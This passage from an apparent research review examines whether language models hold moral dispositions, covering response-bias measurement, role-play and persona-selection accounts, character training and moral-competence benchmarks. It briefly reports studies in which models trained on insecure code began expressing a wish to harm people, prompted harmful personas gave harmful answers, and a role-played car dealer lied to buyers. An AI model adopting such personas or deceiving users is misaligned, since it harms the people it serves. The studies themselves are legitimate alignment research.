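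Oh and Demberg also varied the prompt's punctuation and wording slightly, for a total of 16 formats. Llama 3.1 70B, the largest of the four models in this test, gave the same answer in every format for only 12.6% of the scenarios. Oh and Demberg conclude that the models are incapable of moral reasoning in such dilemmas.

Their results for single attributes support a narrower conclusion. For each of six attributes, they selected about 1,000 scenarios in which the two groups differed only in that attribute. They compared the original format with an altered version that kept the "Case" labels and one that used letters, and counted an answer as changed unless all three agreed. A model that guessed would change its answer 75% of the time. The rates for Llama 3.1 70B, which include some ordinary variation between runs, were:

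| Attribute | Changed answers |
|---|---|
| Sex | 70% |
| Age | 59% |
| Fitness | 59% |
| Social status | 45% |
| Number of characters | 22% |
| Species | 16% |

The model's choices between men and women were barely steadier than guesses. Its preferences for humans over pets and for saving more lives were much more stable. Nearly half of the changes on these two attributes came from the format that put the second label first, which Oh and Demberg suspect was unfamiliar from training. Without that format, the rates of change fall to about 14% for number and 10% for species. These two preferences are reasonable candidates for dispositions, even though a full nine-part profile of the model would be largely worthless.

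Oh and Demberg also ran a control in which one option killed the characters and the other spared everyone. Llama 3.1 70B chose to spare everyone 99% of the time with "Case" labels and 94% of the time with letters. Llama 2 did so 90% of the time with "Case" labels but only 51% with letters, so it failed with the lettered format even on an easy question. Llama 3.1 70B could do the task in both formats, and labels affected its answers mainly when the scenario had no obvious answer.

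The wording of the question may also matter. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) used the original descriptions from the Moral Machine website, and GPT-3.5's answers favored sparing fewer characters, the opposite of Takemoto's result. The paper suggests that Takemoto's phrase "better for autonomous driving" may have caused the difference, but does not test this.

Response bias also complicates a later finding about model size. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) compared 75 model configurations with people by measuring the distance between their nine AMCE scores. Each tenfold increase in size reduced the distance by about 21%, which Takemoto interprets as an improvement in moral judgment. But the distance would also shrink if labels merely had less effect on larger models' answers. The human scores in the follow-up study imply that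 a model with no preferences, scoring 0 on every attribute, would be between 1.1 and 1.2 away from people. The median open-source model in that study was 1.2 away, while GPT-4 was clearly closer, at 0.6 to 0.8.

### Separating a trait from a response bias

Some people tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire says, which psychologists call acquiescence. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of about 10% for its effect in human surveys. The usual remedy is to include reverse-keyed items, for which agreement indicates less of the trait. A questionnaire about keeping promises might contain the forward item "It is wrong to break a promise even if nobody is harmed" and the reverse item "Breaking a promise is fine if nobody is harmed". If someone agrees with both, their answers reveal little about their view of promises.

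Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, turned this idea into a test of where the differences between models come from. They describe the response of model i to item j as

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε.

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, k is the keying of the item (+1 for forward and −1 for reverse), θ is the model's trait, b is its response bias, and ε is noise. The trait shifts answers to forward and reverse items in opposite directions, while the bias shifts both towards the same end of the scale.

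With enough items the noise averages out. The model's mean response to forward items is then

F = θ + b,

and its mean response to reverse items is

R = 2m − θ + b.

Half the difference between the two means gives the trait, and half their sum gives the bias:

θ = m + (F − R)/2,

b = (F + R)/2 − m.

Suppose two respondents fill in the questionnaire about promises on a scale from 1 to 5, so that m is 3.

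| | Forward mean | Reverse mean | Trait | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First respondent | 4 | 4 | 3 + (4 − 4)/2 = 3 | (4 + 4)/2 − 3 = 1 |
| Second respondent | 4 | 2 | 3 + (4 − 2)/2 = 4 | (4 + 2)/2 − 3 = 0 |

The first respondent is neutral about promises and has a habit of agreeing. The second thinks promises matter and has no such habit. If the questionnaire had contained only forward items, both would have scored 4.

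The same equations show what drives the differences within a whole group of respondents. The constant 2m does not affect a covariance, so

Cov(F, R) = Cov(θ + b, b − θ) = Var(b) − Var(θ) + Cov(θ, b) − Cov(b, θ).

The last two terms cancel, which leaves

Cov(F, R) = Var(b) − Var(θ).

If respondents differ mainly in their traits, those with high forward means will have low reverse means, so the covariance between the two means will be negative. If they differ mainly in bias, the two means will rise and fall together, and the covariance will be positive. If trait and bias are independent, the share of the variation due to bias is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation between the two means.

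### The results for 56 models

Meyer and colleagues tested 56 models. Of these, 46 were open-source, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and ten were proprietary models available in April and May 2026, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini. The researchers used 29 instruments, meaning scales or tasks that each measure one trait. Five came from a 300-item personality questionnaire, and 24 measured willingness to take risks through self-descriptions or choices such as lotteries. The researchers gave the model each item in a new conversation at temperature 0.

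The personality questionnaire has a good balance of forward and reverse items, and 20,993 people had already completed it. On neuroticism, the correlation between forward and reverse means was −0.82 for people and +0.68 for models. By the formula, bias accounted for 9% of the variation between people and 84% of the variation between models. Across the five personality traits, bias accounted for 9% to 16% of the variation between people and 81% to 90% of the variation between models.

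Five models each gave the same number for every item. Excluding them lowers the correlations somewhat, but bias still accounts for about 78% to 87% of the variation.

The percentages cover only the personality questionnaire. For all 29 instruments, Meyer and colleagues instead compared the share of reverse items with internal consistency (how well the answers agree). Researchers flip the scores of reverse items before calculating internal consistency. After flipping, a forward item measures θ + b and a reverse item measures θ − b. Bias therefore makes two forward items look consistent with each other but a forward and a reverse item look inconsistent.

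The models' internal consistency fell almost in a straight line as the share of reverse items rose, with a correlation of −0.95 across the instruments. The models looked more consistent than people on instruments with few or no reverse items, but their consistency was close to zero on balanced instruments. For people, the correlation was only −0.41, and their answers remained consistent on balanced instruments. High internal consistency on an unbalanced questionnaire is therefore poor evidence that a model has the trait in question.

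This also means that researchers could give a model a different profile by choosing different items. When Meyer and colleagues scored the forward and reverse items separately, the average person's two profiles were nearly the same, but many models' profiles were far apart. Proprietary models had about half as much bias as open-source ones on average, but even Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 showed substantial differences.

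### How far the result reaches moral claims

Meyer and colleagues did not test moral verdicts, and they say their results may not extend to other subjects. Many personality items also suit language models badly. A model's answer to "I like to go to parties" is hard to interpret because the item assumes the respondent has a social life, an assumption that isn't needed when the question is whether someone else acted wrongly.

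A high share of bias also does not show that the models lack traits, because the share can be high when the models differ little in the trait. Suppose 56 models all think promises matter. Their traits lie around 4 on the five-point scale with a standard deviation of 0.2, and their biases have a standard deviation of 0.5. Bias then accounts for 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04), or 86%, of the variation between them, but practically every model's trait is well above the neutral point. Shared moral dispositions are quite plausible, because developers train their models on similar text and towards similar standards of behaviour. The four models in Scherrer and colleagues' study that agreed closely even on ambiguous scenarios may be an example.

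This explanation does not fit the personality profiles. If the models shared strong traits, their trait estimates would cluster away from the midpoint, but Meyer and colleagues found them close to it. Researchers have to test separately whether moral verdicts follow the same pattern.

*Machine individuality* (2026), which Wulff co-wrote, found evidence that models' answers can contain stable differences that response bias does not explain. It analysed models' ratings of words on 14 scales, including one for morality, and separated what the models had in common from each model's general tendency to give high or low ratings. Models' individual reactions to particular words still accounted for 4.8% to 34.0% of the variation, depending on the scale. These figures are not directly comparable with the 81% to 90%, because the total here also includes variation between words.

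Meyer and colleagues found that bias tends to fall with capability, though the evidence is uneven. Among the open-source models, the relationship between bias and size was weak and not statistically significant for any of the five traits. The proprietary models were less biased, and on agreeableness and conscientiousness they matched the typical person. Most of the models studied were small, so the headline percentages probably overstate the bias of the best current models.

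### Balanced tests on moral dilemmas

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, ran the most direct test of this point, with ten recent models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families and 20 moral dilemmas. The basic method resembles that of Meyer and colleagues. Huang asked whether the model approved of an action and, separately, whether it opposed it. A model with a settled view should answer "yes" to one question and "no" to the other. If p₊ is the probability that it supports the action when support requires a "yes", and p₋ is the same probability when support requires a "no", then

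stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1,

bias = p₊ − p₋.

A model that supports the action 90% of the time in the first format and 40% in the second has a stance of +0.3 and a bias of +0.5. Huang also varied the order of the two answers and, in some versions, replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. These changes made it possible to distinguish a preference for a word from a preference for a position.

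Every model showed some response bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest apparent bias, −0.91 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Of this, −0.70 was a pull towards the word "no" and −0.21 a pull towards the second option. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had an apparent bias of only −0.08 on the same questions, but with neutral labels it had a bias of +0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed, whether approval or opposition. The newest models were not consistently the least biased, so Meyer and colleagues' trend may not simply continue.

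The biases were largest where a model was close to undecided and mostly disappeared where it had a clear view, which agrees with Oh and Demberg's control. Response bias therefore distorts answers most on difficult dilemmas, the cases researchers usually choose to find out what a model values.

Huang nevertheless found fairly stable stances. The models rated each course of action in 24 formats that differed in wording or scale, and the ratings agreed well across formats. The stances ranged from strongly in favour to strongly against, depending on the dilemma, and the models broadly agreed on which actions were more acceptable. Huang also let the models give their decisions in their own words, without labels, and had another model classify the answers. The median correlation between these decisions and the ratings was 0.87. Here the models look like the 56 imaginary ones with shared views about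 promises, so the personality results do not fully apply to moral dilemmas.

Averaging a model's answers across both orders of the options can make a model that always picks the same letter appear neutral. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) checked how often this happened with nine models on 18 dilemmas that had no obvious answer. Claude Opus 4.8, used through Anthropic's subscription software, mostly gave the same letter in both orders on 61% of the dilemmas, compared with about 34% expected by chance from an indifferent model. With direct access and reasoning switched on, the rate fell to 22% for Opus and from 100% to 22% for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

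Some disagreements between models remained after this check. Won and colleagues counted only dilemmas on which two models were on opposite sides by a clear margin, because a model that always gives the same letter ends up at 50% and so cannot be clearly on the opposite side from another model. These dilemmas accounted for 73% to 88% of the measured distance between Grok-3 and five other models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

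Comparisons between models may also be more reliable than absolute scores. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) measured the cultural values of 20 models under different roles, topics, languages and temperatures. Scores moved by more than 20% of the scale, but the models stayed in much the same order. If the options are unbalanced, a stable preference for one label could also produce a stable order, so the order does not prove that a model holds a value.

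People's moral judgments also depend on the order and wording of questions, and according to *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), it is unsettled whether the effect is larger in language models. Format effects alone therefore cannot show that a model has no moral dispositions, unless they also show that people have none. They do show that a score from a single format is weak evidence of a moral disposition. Even a score from a well-balanced test may not predict what advice the model gives.

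## The view that a model plays characters and has no single framework

Even a well-balanced test may capture only one of the many characters a model can play. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) argues that we should understand a chatbot's answers as role-play. A language model learns from text by and about all kinds of people, so it can continue a sermon as a preacher would or a ransom note as a kidnapper would. A chatbot's system prompt usually describes a helpful assistant, and the model then produces what such an assistant would probably say. On this account, a moral verdict belongs to the character that the prompt calls up, and the model has no beliefs, goals or "true authentic voice" of its own.

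Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to an improviser. At any point in a conversation, many characters fit what the chatbot has already said, and each further sentence rules some of them out. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks what the object was. The chatbot names something that fits all its answers. But if the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits, which would not happen if it had chosen one at the start. Similarly, a chatbot that has condemned a lie told for profit could still go on to speak as a strict moralist or an easygoing pragmatist.

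Shanahan and colleagues point out that a model could settle on an object by writing it in a hidden note. Many current models could do this in the hidden text they write before they answer.

### How role-play differs from noise

The role-play view predicts that a model's moral answers can shift because a new prompt suggests a different speaker. It also predicts that verdicts on unrelated questions will shift together, since they all depend on who is speaking. If the answers were only noise, they would vary without any pattern.

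Suppose a prompt leaves two characters equally likely. A moralist condemns breaking a promise in 90% of runs and cheating on taxes in 90% of runs, while a pragmatist condemns each in 10%. The model will condemn each act in 50% of runs, as it would if it tossed a coin. But if researchers ask both questions in one conversation, the two verdicts will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), compared with 50% for coin tosses. Studies that ask every question in a new conversation cannot detect this agreement, because a different character may answer each time. The verdicts in one conversation might also agree because the model repeats its first answer. To rule that out, researchers could word the questions so that the moralist has to say "yes" to one and "no" to the other.

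A low noise floor, meaning little variation when a prompt is repeated, is also compatible with role-play. In an example from Shanahan and colleagues, a model plays a dishonest car dealer. It lies about the car's age to a buyer who knows only the mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only the age. The model could tell each buyer the same lie every time the prompt is repeated, so researchers would have to change the buyer to see that the lie depends on what the buyer knows.

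*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) found that changing the description of a character can affect a model's answers more than repeating the question does. In the study, 31 models answered 20 times as each of 30 real survey respondents, based on descriptions of them. On one question with a five-point scale, answers for the same description had an average standard deviation of only 0.21 points. Gemini 3 Flash's average answers for different descriptions had a standard deviation of 0.95 points, but they followed a single entry in the description and had almost no relation to the real people's answers. Another model answered 2 nearly every time, regardless of the description. A prompted character can therefore give consistent answers without resembling the person it imitates.

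### The default assistant

Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about base models, which have not been post-trained, and said it was unclear how far their account applied after post-training. The main reply is that post-training produces a default character, the assistant, which is much more stable than the other characters a model plays.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this character inside Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, such as consultant and ghost, and answer 240 questions under five instructions per role. For each role, they averaged the model's internal numerical states over its answers. They then calculated the directions along which the roles differed most. Between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation.

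The strongest direction was very similar in all three models, with bards and ghosts towards one end and evaluators and consultants towards the other. The default assistant was only 3% of the range from the end, but much nearer the middle on the other leading directions. It therefore corresponds to something consistent inside the models, which is good evidence that it is more than one role among hundreds.

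Lu and colleagues ran 100 simulated conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed near the default when they helped with code or writing, but moved away from it when users discussed emotional problems or questioned the models about their own nature. The models' position depended mostly on the user's latest message.

Prompted characters also behaved very differently from the default. When a prompt assigned a role chosen to encourage harmful answers, the models gave such answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% without the role. Keeping the models' internal states within the assistant's usual range (a form of activation steering) removed nearly 60% of the harmful answers in the two models where Lu and colleagues tried it, so the position of those states probably helps cause the behaviour. But distance from the default does not determine a character's values. An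 angel and a demon were about equally far from it, and the demon gave more harmful answers.

These results support the claim that the default assistant rarely helps with harmful requests. Lu and colleagues did not test whether its verdicts on moral cases follow a framework.

### How training selects a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, combine role-play with the idea of a default. They suggest that a model first learns to simulate many characters, and that post-training then acts as evidence about which of them the assistant is. In the notation of probability,

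P(character | training) ∝ P(training answers | character) × P(character).

Suppose the assistant is initially 99% likely to be a competent helper and 1% likely to be a saboteur. Developers then train the model on code with security flaws, which the saboteur would write 50% of the time and the helper 5%. Each example multiplies the saboteur's odds by ten, so two examples would raise its probability from 1% to about 50%. If the user had asked for flawed code, perhaps for a class on security, both characters would have written it and the odds would have stayed the same.

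Experiments fit the view that a model plays characters. Marks and colleagues describe models that learned to write insecure code and then expressed a desire to harm people in unrelated conversations. When the training prompts explicitly requested insecure code, the models did not develop this broader behavior, even though the code was the same. This difference is hard to explain if training only teaches separate habits. The result also means that a developer could change a model's moral verdicts without training it on any moral question.

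Under the persona selection model, training narrows the range of assistant characters a model might play but leaves more than one, and the conversation narrows the range further. Many of these characters could be similar and share a moral framework, but if the model's moral answers differ between two prompts, it could also be because the model is playing a different character in each.

An experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests that the assistant's preferences also affect text outside the assistant's own turns. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user tosses a coin to choose the model's next task, with heads for a probability puzzle and tails for planning to poison a city's water. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, it favoured whichever side led to the task it preferred as an assistant,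 while its base model was usually close to 50–50. The preference could have spread from the assistant to other characters, or post-training could have created a goal that belongs to no character. Marks and colleagues do not think their evidence settles the question.

### What could hold a moral framework

In a claim that "the model" has a moral framework, "the model" could mean the trained weights (the numbers set by training), the default character, a prompted character, or the deployed product. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) points out that one name in a chat window may cover weights, system prompts, safety filters and software that passes requests between several models. It argues that anyone who infers a mental state from a chatbot's words must specify what is supposed to have that state.

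Suppose a greeting-card company builds an app on a language model. A user says she praised her brother's terrible novel to spare his feelings and asks whether that was wrong. The table shows invented results for the claim "It puts honesty before kindness".

| Possible bearer | Result | Is the claim true of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Default character | Without a system prompt, it condemns this lie and similar ones in 90% of runs | Yes |
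| Prompted character | As a doting grandmother, it condemns them in 10% of runs | No |
| Deployed product | It uses the grandmother, and a filter removes any criticism of the user | No |
| Trained weights | They produce both characters | Only under some prompts |

The grandmother also differs from the app. She sometimes condemns a white lie, but the app's users will never see such a condemnation. A researcher who tested the model without the company's prompt and filter would describe the default character correctly but be wrong about the app.

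Real products may also differ from their models. Won and colleagues' tests suggest this, since they found two rates of position bias for Claude Opus 4.8. A version name doesn't guarantee stable answers, because those of one fixed model version drifted within nine days.

Researchers would need to find principles that hold whichever character is speaking before they could attribute a framework to the weights. This is a much harder test than asking the default assistant the same question in different words. *Incoherent Values?* contrasts role-play with Mazeika and colleagues' claim that models have stable values, but the two are compatible if the stable values belong only to the default character.

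Some evidence suggests that a model's internal preferences depend on the character it plays. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes an experiment in which Gilg and colleagues found an internal direction that tracked how much the assistant liked a task. The direction was strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for writing a phishing email. When the model adopted an evil character, the same direction became strongly active for phishing. If both characters shared one set of preferences, the activation should not have changed this way.

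Some prompted characters are shallow. Beckmann and Butlin report that an assistant told to play Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, still refuses harmful requests, while a more deeply induced Voldemort does not. A moral verdict given in character may therefore reflect the assistant's limits on what it will say rather than the character's values.

Philosophers disagree about whether any of these candidates has a mind. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Jonathan Birch thinks the character that seems to persist through a conversation is an illusion. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that characters exist and have beliefs and desires. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users talk to something that is tied to a single conversation and its memory and has "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires".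 Beckmann and Butlin take three candidates seriously: a model running in one conversation, the part of that conversation in which one character is active, and the mechanisms that produce a character wherever it appears. If Chalmers is right, researchers who ask each survey question in a new conversation are questioning a different respondent each time, even if the respondents all behave alike.

### One person asked again, or a population?

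Suppose a model answers "wrong" in 80 runs out of 100. The model could resemble one uncertain person who leans towards "wrong", or a group of 100 people, 80 of whom say "wrong". Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, noted that researchers had used both interpretations without agreeing on one.

Whether researchers treat a model as one individual or as many characters affects which statistics make sense. Factor analysis, for example, infers traits from which questionnaire answers vary together across respondents, so it needs a group. When Sühr and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 without assigning them characters or fixing their first answer, the answers varied too little for this method, even at higher temperatures. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025)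 treated each model as an individual and left out factor analysis because it was unclear what a proper sample of individuals would be.

Newer models' answers also vary less than people's do. *CogGym* (2026) sampled repeated answers at temperature 1 and compared their spread with the spread among people. GPT-5.2 had 72% of the human spread, Gemini 3.1 Pro 38% and Claude Opus 10%. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) gave GPT-5-mini descriptions of people and found that the variance between its repeated answers was 12% of the variance among real people that such descriptions leave unexplained. The share ranged from 4.5% for life satisfaction to 31.5% for loyalty towards leaders.

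The comparison with one person fits better, but not for every model. According to *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), people asked the same personality question twice in a survey give the same answer about 73% of the time. A Gemma model did so 99% of the time and a Qwen model only 54%. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) asked models two survey questions ten times for each of 340 respondent descriptions. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement between runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.97 to 0.98, and GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 to 0.77.

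These studies mostly used questions about personality and opinions, so the figures could differ for moral dilemmas. Still, a hundred runs of one prompt are best treated as a hundred measurements of one respondent. They show precisely how often it gives each answer, but they don't justify statistics that require a hundred different respondents. Many researchers create more variety by assigning the model characters, but Jung and colleagues warn that the results may depend on which characters the researchers choose.

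### What a developer's published values show

Some developers publish the values they want their models to have, as Anthropic does in its constitution for Claude and OpenAI does in its Model Spec. Both companies use these documents in training. Marks and colleagues write that Claude's constitution helps make Claude what it is by describing a kind of AI character that earlier texts did not contain.

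Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, tested whether a written description can change a model's behaviour. They wrote 11 short constitutions, each with about ten first-person statements, for characters such as a loving, a sarcastic and a malicious assistant. They had a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, write example replies in character. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, first on these replies and then on text in which the new characters described themselves or talked to copies of themselves.

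To measure the effect, the researchers offered a model two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without revealing its choice. They used GLM 4.5 Air to judge from the reply which trait the model had picked. They then used 25,000 such choices to rank about 150 traits. The average correlation between the three models' rankings was 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. Training also suppressed traits that conflicted with a constitution but were not mentioned in it.

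When Maiya and colleagues told the models to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves, the trained models generally kept their new characters more reliably than models that had only received a system prompt. One would expect this if training had changed the default character.

The experiment shows that a document can shape a character, but most of the 11 characters differed more in manner than in morals. The models were small, and GLM 4.5 Air both wrote the training examples and judged the choice of traits, which could have inflated the agreement. There is little public evidence about the largest models. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* (2026) describes character training as largely unexplored in the public literature as of mid-2026.

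A published document is therefore good evidence of what a developer intended and some evidence of what the default character will do, but it cannot show that the training worked. The models that learned to write insecure code acquired much broader tendencies than their training examples contained, and a developer could cause unintended changes in the same way. A model's description of its values in the document's terms is also weak evidence that the training worked, because a model could learn to recite a constitution without applying it.

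A better test would use the constitution to predict verdicts on cases it does not discuss. If it says that honesty matters more than politeness, the model should condemn the false praise of the novel more often after training than before. It should also condemn dishonesty more often in cases about job references and medical advice. Even then, the result would apply only to the default character, and the greeting-card company could still have the model play a doting grandmother instead.

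## The view that competence depends on why the answer is given

A model can give the right verdict for the wrong reason, whichever character it plays. Suppose it condemns a nurse for reading a neighbour's medical records. It may have responded to the neighbour's lack of consent, or it may have learned from its training text that stories about nurses and private records usually end in disgrace. Both explanations predict condemnation here, but if the neighbour had asked the nurse to look, only the second would still predict it.

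Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem in *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models*, a *Nature* paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities. UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of one of those universities, summarises their distinction between moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate answers, and moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. The philosopher Joshua May, one of the paper's authors, does not believe that current models have moral competence but thinks future ones might.

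*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) traces the distinction between competence and performance to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who separated a speaker's knowledge of a language from her use of it on a given occasion. A tourist who has memorised one Hungarian sentence can say it perfectly without knowing the language. Haas and colleagues argue that most tests of moral ability measure only performance.

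### Three difficulties

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* describes the facsimile problem, which is that a model may imitate the surface form of moral reasoning without having any stable commitments. Models have learned from text that includes the standard moral test questions, their answers and much commentary on both. Haas and colleagues therefore propose adversarial tests, with new questions that a model will answer wrongly if it guesses the expected answer.

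One of their examples involves artificial insemination that makes a man both father and half-brother to a child. If a man donated sperm to his infertile son and the son's wife, for example, the son would be the child's father in everyday life and its half-brother by descent. No blood relatives have sex or conceive a child together, so a model that condemned the case as incest would be responding to a resemblance. An answer that addressed how the family would explain the arrangement to the child would be closer to what matters.

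The second difficulty is moral multidimensionality, meaning that many considerations bear on a case and their importance depends on the context. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but usually not if the lie protects a surprise party. The day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues want researchers to confirm a model's competence by substituting both kinds of detail into the same question. A competent model should change its verdict for the party but not for the day of the week. Such tests soon become large, since ten details with two possible values each give 1,024 versions of one question.

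The third difficulty is pluralism, which the two summaries describe differently. UAB Reporter describes it as variation in moral norms between cultures and areas of life, so a single answer key will not work and it is hard to say which answers are right. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes it as a model's ability to answer from several incompatible moral perspectives, much as the role-play view would predict, which makes it hard to say whose competence the test measures.

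Snoswell and colleagues reviewed 69 papers and found that 52 nevertheless compared models' judgments with a reference standard, while only 10 assessed whether a verdict was reasonable. They would prefer to hold models to the standards people in a diverse society apply to each other. A model's verdicts should fall within an acceptable range, it should have adequate reasons for them and treat similar cases alike, and its mistakes should be reasonable.

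### Finding what matters in a case

Written test questions usually contain little besides the morally relevant details. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways in which question writers give the answer away. They leave out irrelevant details, use loaded verbs such as "steal" and "lie", and present the story as a dilemma that needs a decision. Even a reader who knew nothing about ethics could assume that every remaining detail mattered. Snoswell and two colleagues, all of whom also worked on that paper, compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the last 1%.

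Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments to find out how much this help matters. They tested GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3, all since replaced by newer models. The models and a group of people without philosophical training read a case and did five things:

- identified its morally relevant features;
- weighted them by importance;
- said why each one mattered;
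- reached an overall judgment;
- said what further information would help.

Nearly 600 other people then compared the answers in pairs and chose the better one for each task.

The first experiment used 12 cases from published research. The second used 12 unpublished ones, without morally loaded language and with the relevant features placed among irrelevant details. Kilov and colleagues analysed the choices with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each respondent a score β such that

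P(i is preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(βj − βi)).

They set the human score to 0. The formula turns a model's score into the probability that a reader prefers its answer to the human one. For the first task, identifying the relevant features, the probabilities are:

| Model | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
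| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

No model did significantly worse than people on any of the five tasks in the first experiment. In the second, three models did worse at identifying the relevant features, and two of these also did worse at weighting them. The models did no worse than people at giving reasons and reaching a conclusion. Kilov and colleagues conclude that testing models on standard cases may substantially overestimate their moral reasoning, because these cases remove the need to work out what is relevant.

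The decline is real but modest, and its cause is uncertain because the new cases differed from the old ones in several ways: the models could not have seen them in training, their wording was more neutral, and they contained more distractions. The comparison also favored the humans, because the researchers picked the best of several human answers to each case but used the first answer from each model. Professional philosophers, who took part only in the second experiment, did no better than the other people. Either philosophical training does not help with such cases, or the readers could not tell that it had helped.

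A more direct test would add irrelevant details to a case and leave the rest unchanged. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) did something close to this with eight models. The alterations changed how many features the models listed but hardly changed what the lists were about, and the paper draws an optimistic conclusion about moral competence. This is good evidence that distractions did not mislead the models, but weaker evidence that they had found the right features to begin with, since a model that always overlooked consent would also produce stable lists.

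### What readers' approval shows

The experiments by Kilov and colleagues measure which answers readers prefer. Other studies also measure people's approval, and the models often do well. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, for example, people rated a language model's evaluations of wrongdoing higher than those written by humans, by a wider margin for moral wrongs than for breaches of convention.

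In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) studied what such approval depends on. They collected answers to 60 scenarios, some moral and some not, from 30 people and two GPT-3.5 models that were obsolete long before the study appeared. Each answer gave a yes-or-no verdict and a short justification. Another 153 people read the answers, guessed whether a person or a machine had written each one, and said whether they agreed with it. They guessed correctly 64% of the time for the older model and 71% for the newer one.

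Readers agreed more with human answers than with the machine's when the scenario had no moral stakes. They agreed more with the machine's answers in "personal" dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley, although this difference was statistically clear only for the newer model. Readers agreed less with answers they believed came from a machine, regardless of who had written them. The belief may have lowered their opinion of the answer, or they may have assumed that answers they disliked were the machine's.

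The agreement score also combined agreement with the verdict and agreement with the justification. The newer model endorsed harmful acts in personal dilemmas less often than people did, so some readers may have preferred its answers only because they shared its verdict, for example that it is wrong to push someone off a footbridge.

Even a perfect measure of approval would not show how a model reached its answer, because readers see only the text. One model might weigh the five lives against the one, reach a verdict and describe that reasoning. Another might settle on "no" because the scenario resembles others where "no" was the usual answer, and then write a defence. If the texts are identical, readers will approve of them equally. Approval is reasonable evidence that a justification is persuasive, and perhaps that it would be useful as advice, but a skilled writer can justify either answer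 persuasively.

A written justification is called faithful if it matches what produced the verdict. Researchers would have to test for this separately, and Snoswell and colleagues found no such test in the 69 papers they surveyed.

### One dataset and two conclusions

*MoReBench* (2025) replaced readers' overall impressions with detailed criteria, which professional philosophers wrote for each of 1,000 moral dilemmas. One model writes an analysis of the dilemma, and a second model judges whether the analysis meets each criterion. The score is the weighted share of criteria met. Zhu and Lazar re-examined 13 models in June 2026. Most of them, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored around 70% on the 500 public dilemmas.

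Zhu and Lazar argue that a score of 70% does not show that even the best models miss almost a third of what matters. One reason is that models cover more when they write a marking scheme than when they write an analysis. The other is that Zhu and Lazar found many of the philosophers' criteria too demanding.

Suppose an invented dilemma asks whether to report a brother who steals from his employer. One criterion might be "Explains honestly that reporting him would cost him his job and his family's trust". An analysis that discusses the job but not the family would fail this criterion completely. It would pass the more general criterion "Considers how reporting him would affect the brother", even though the two criteria share most of their moral content.

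To test for this effect, Zhu and Lazar found 5,181 pairs in which a philosopher's criterion and a model's criterion made the same or nearly the same point, and applied both to the same analyses. The analyses met the philosophers' versions 81.4% of the time and the models' versions 89.4% of the time. They also had GPT-5.4 check all 11,450 of the philosophers' criteria against *MoReBench*'s own instruction that a criterion should reflect what most good answers would include. Where a criterion failed, GPT-5.4 proposed more general wording, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. This altered 44% of the criteria and raised the average score from 70.9% to 89.3%, although the models' analyses had not changed.

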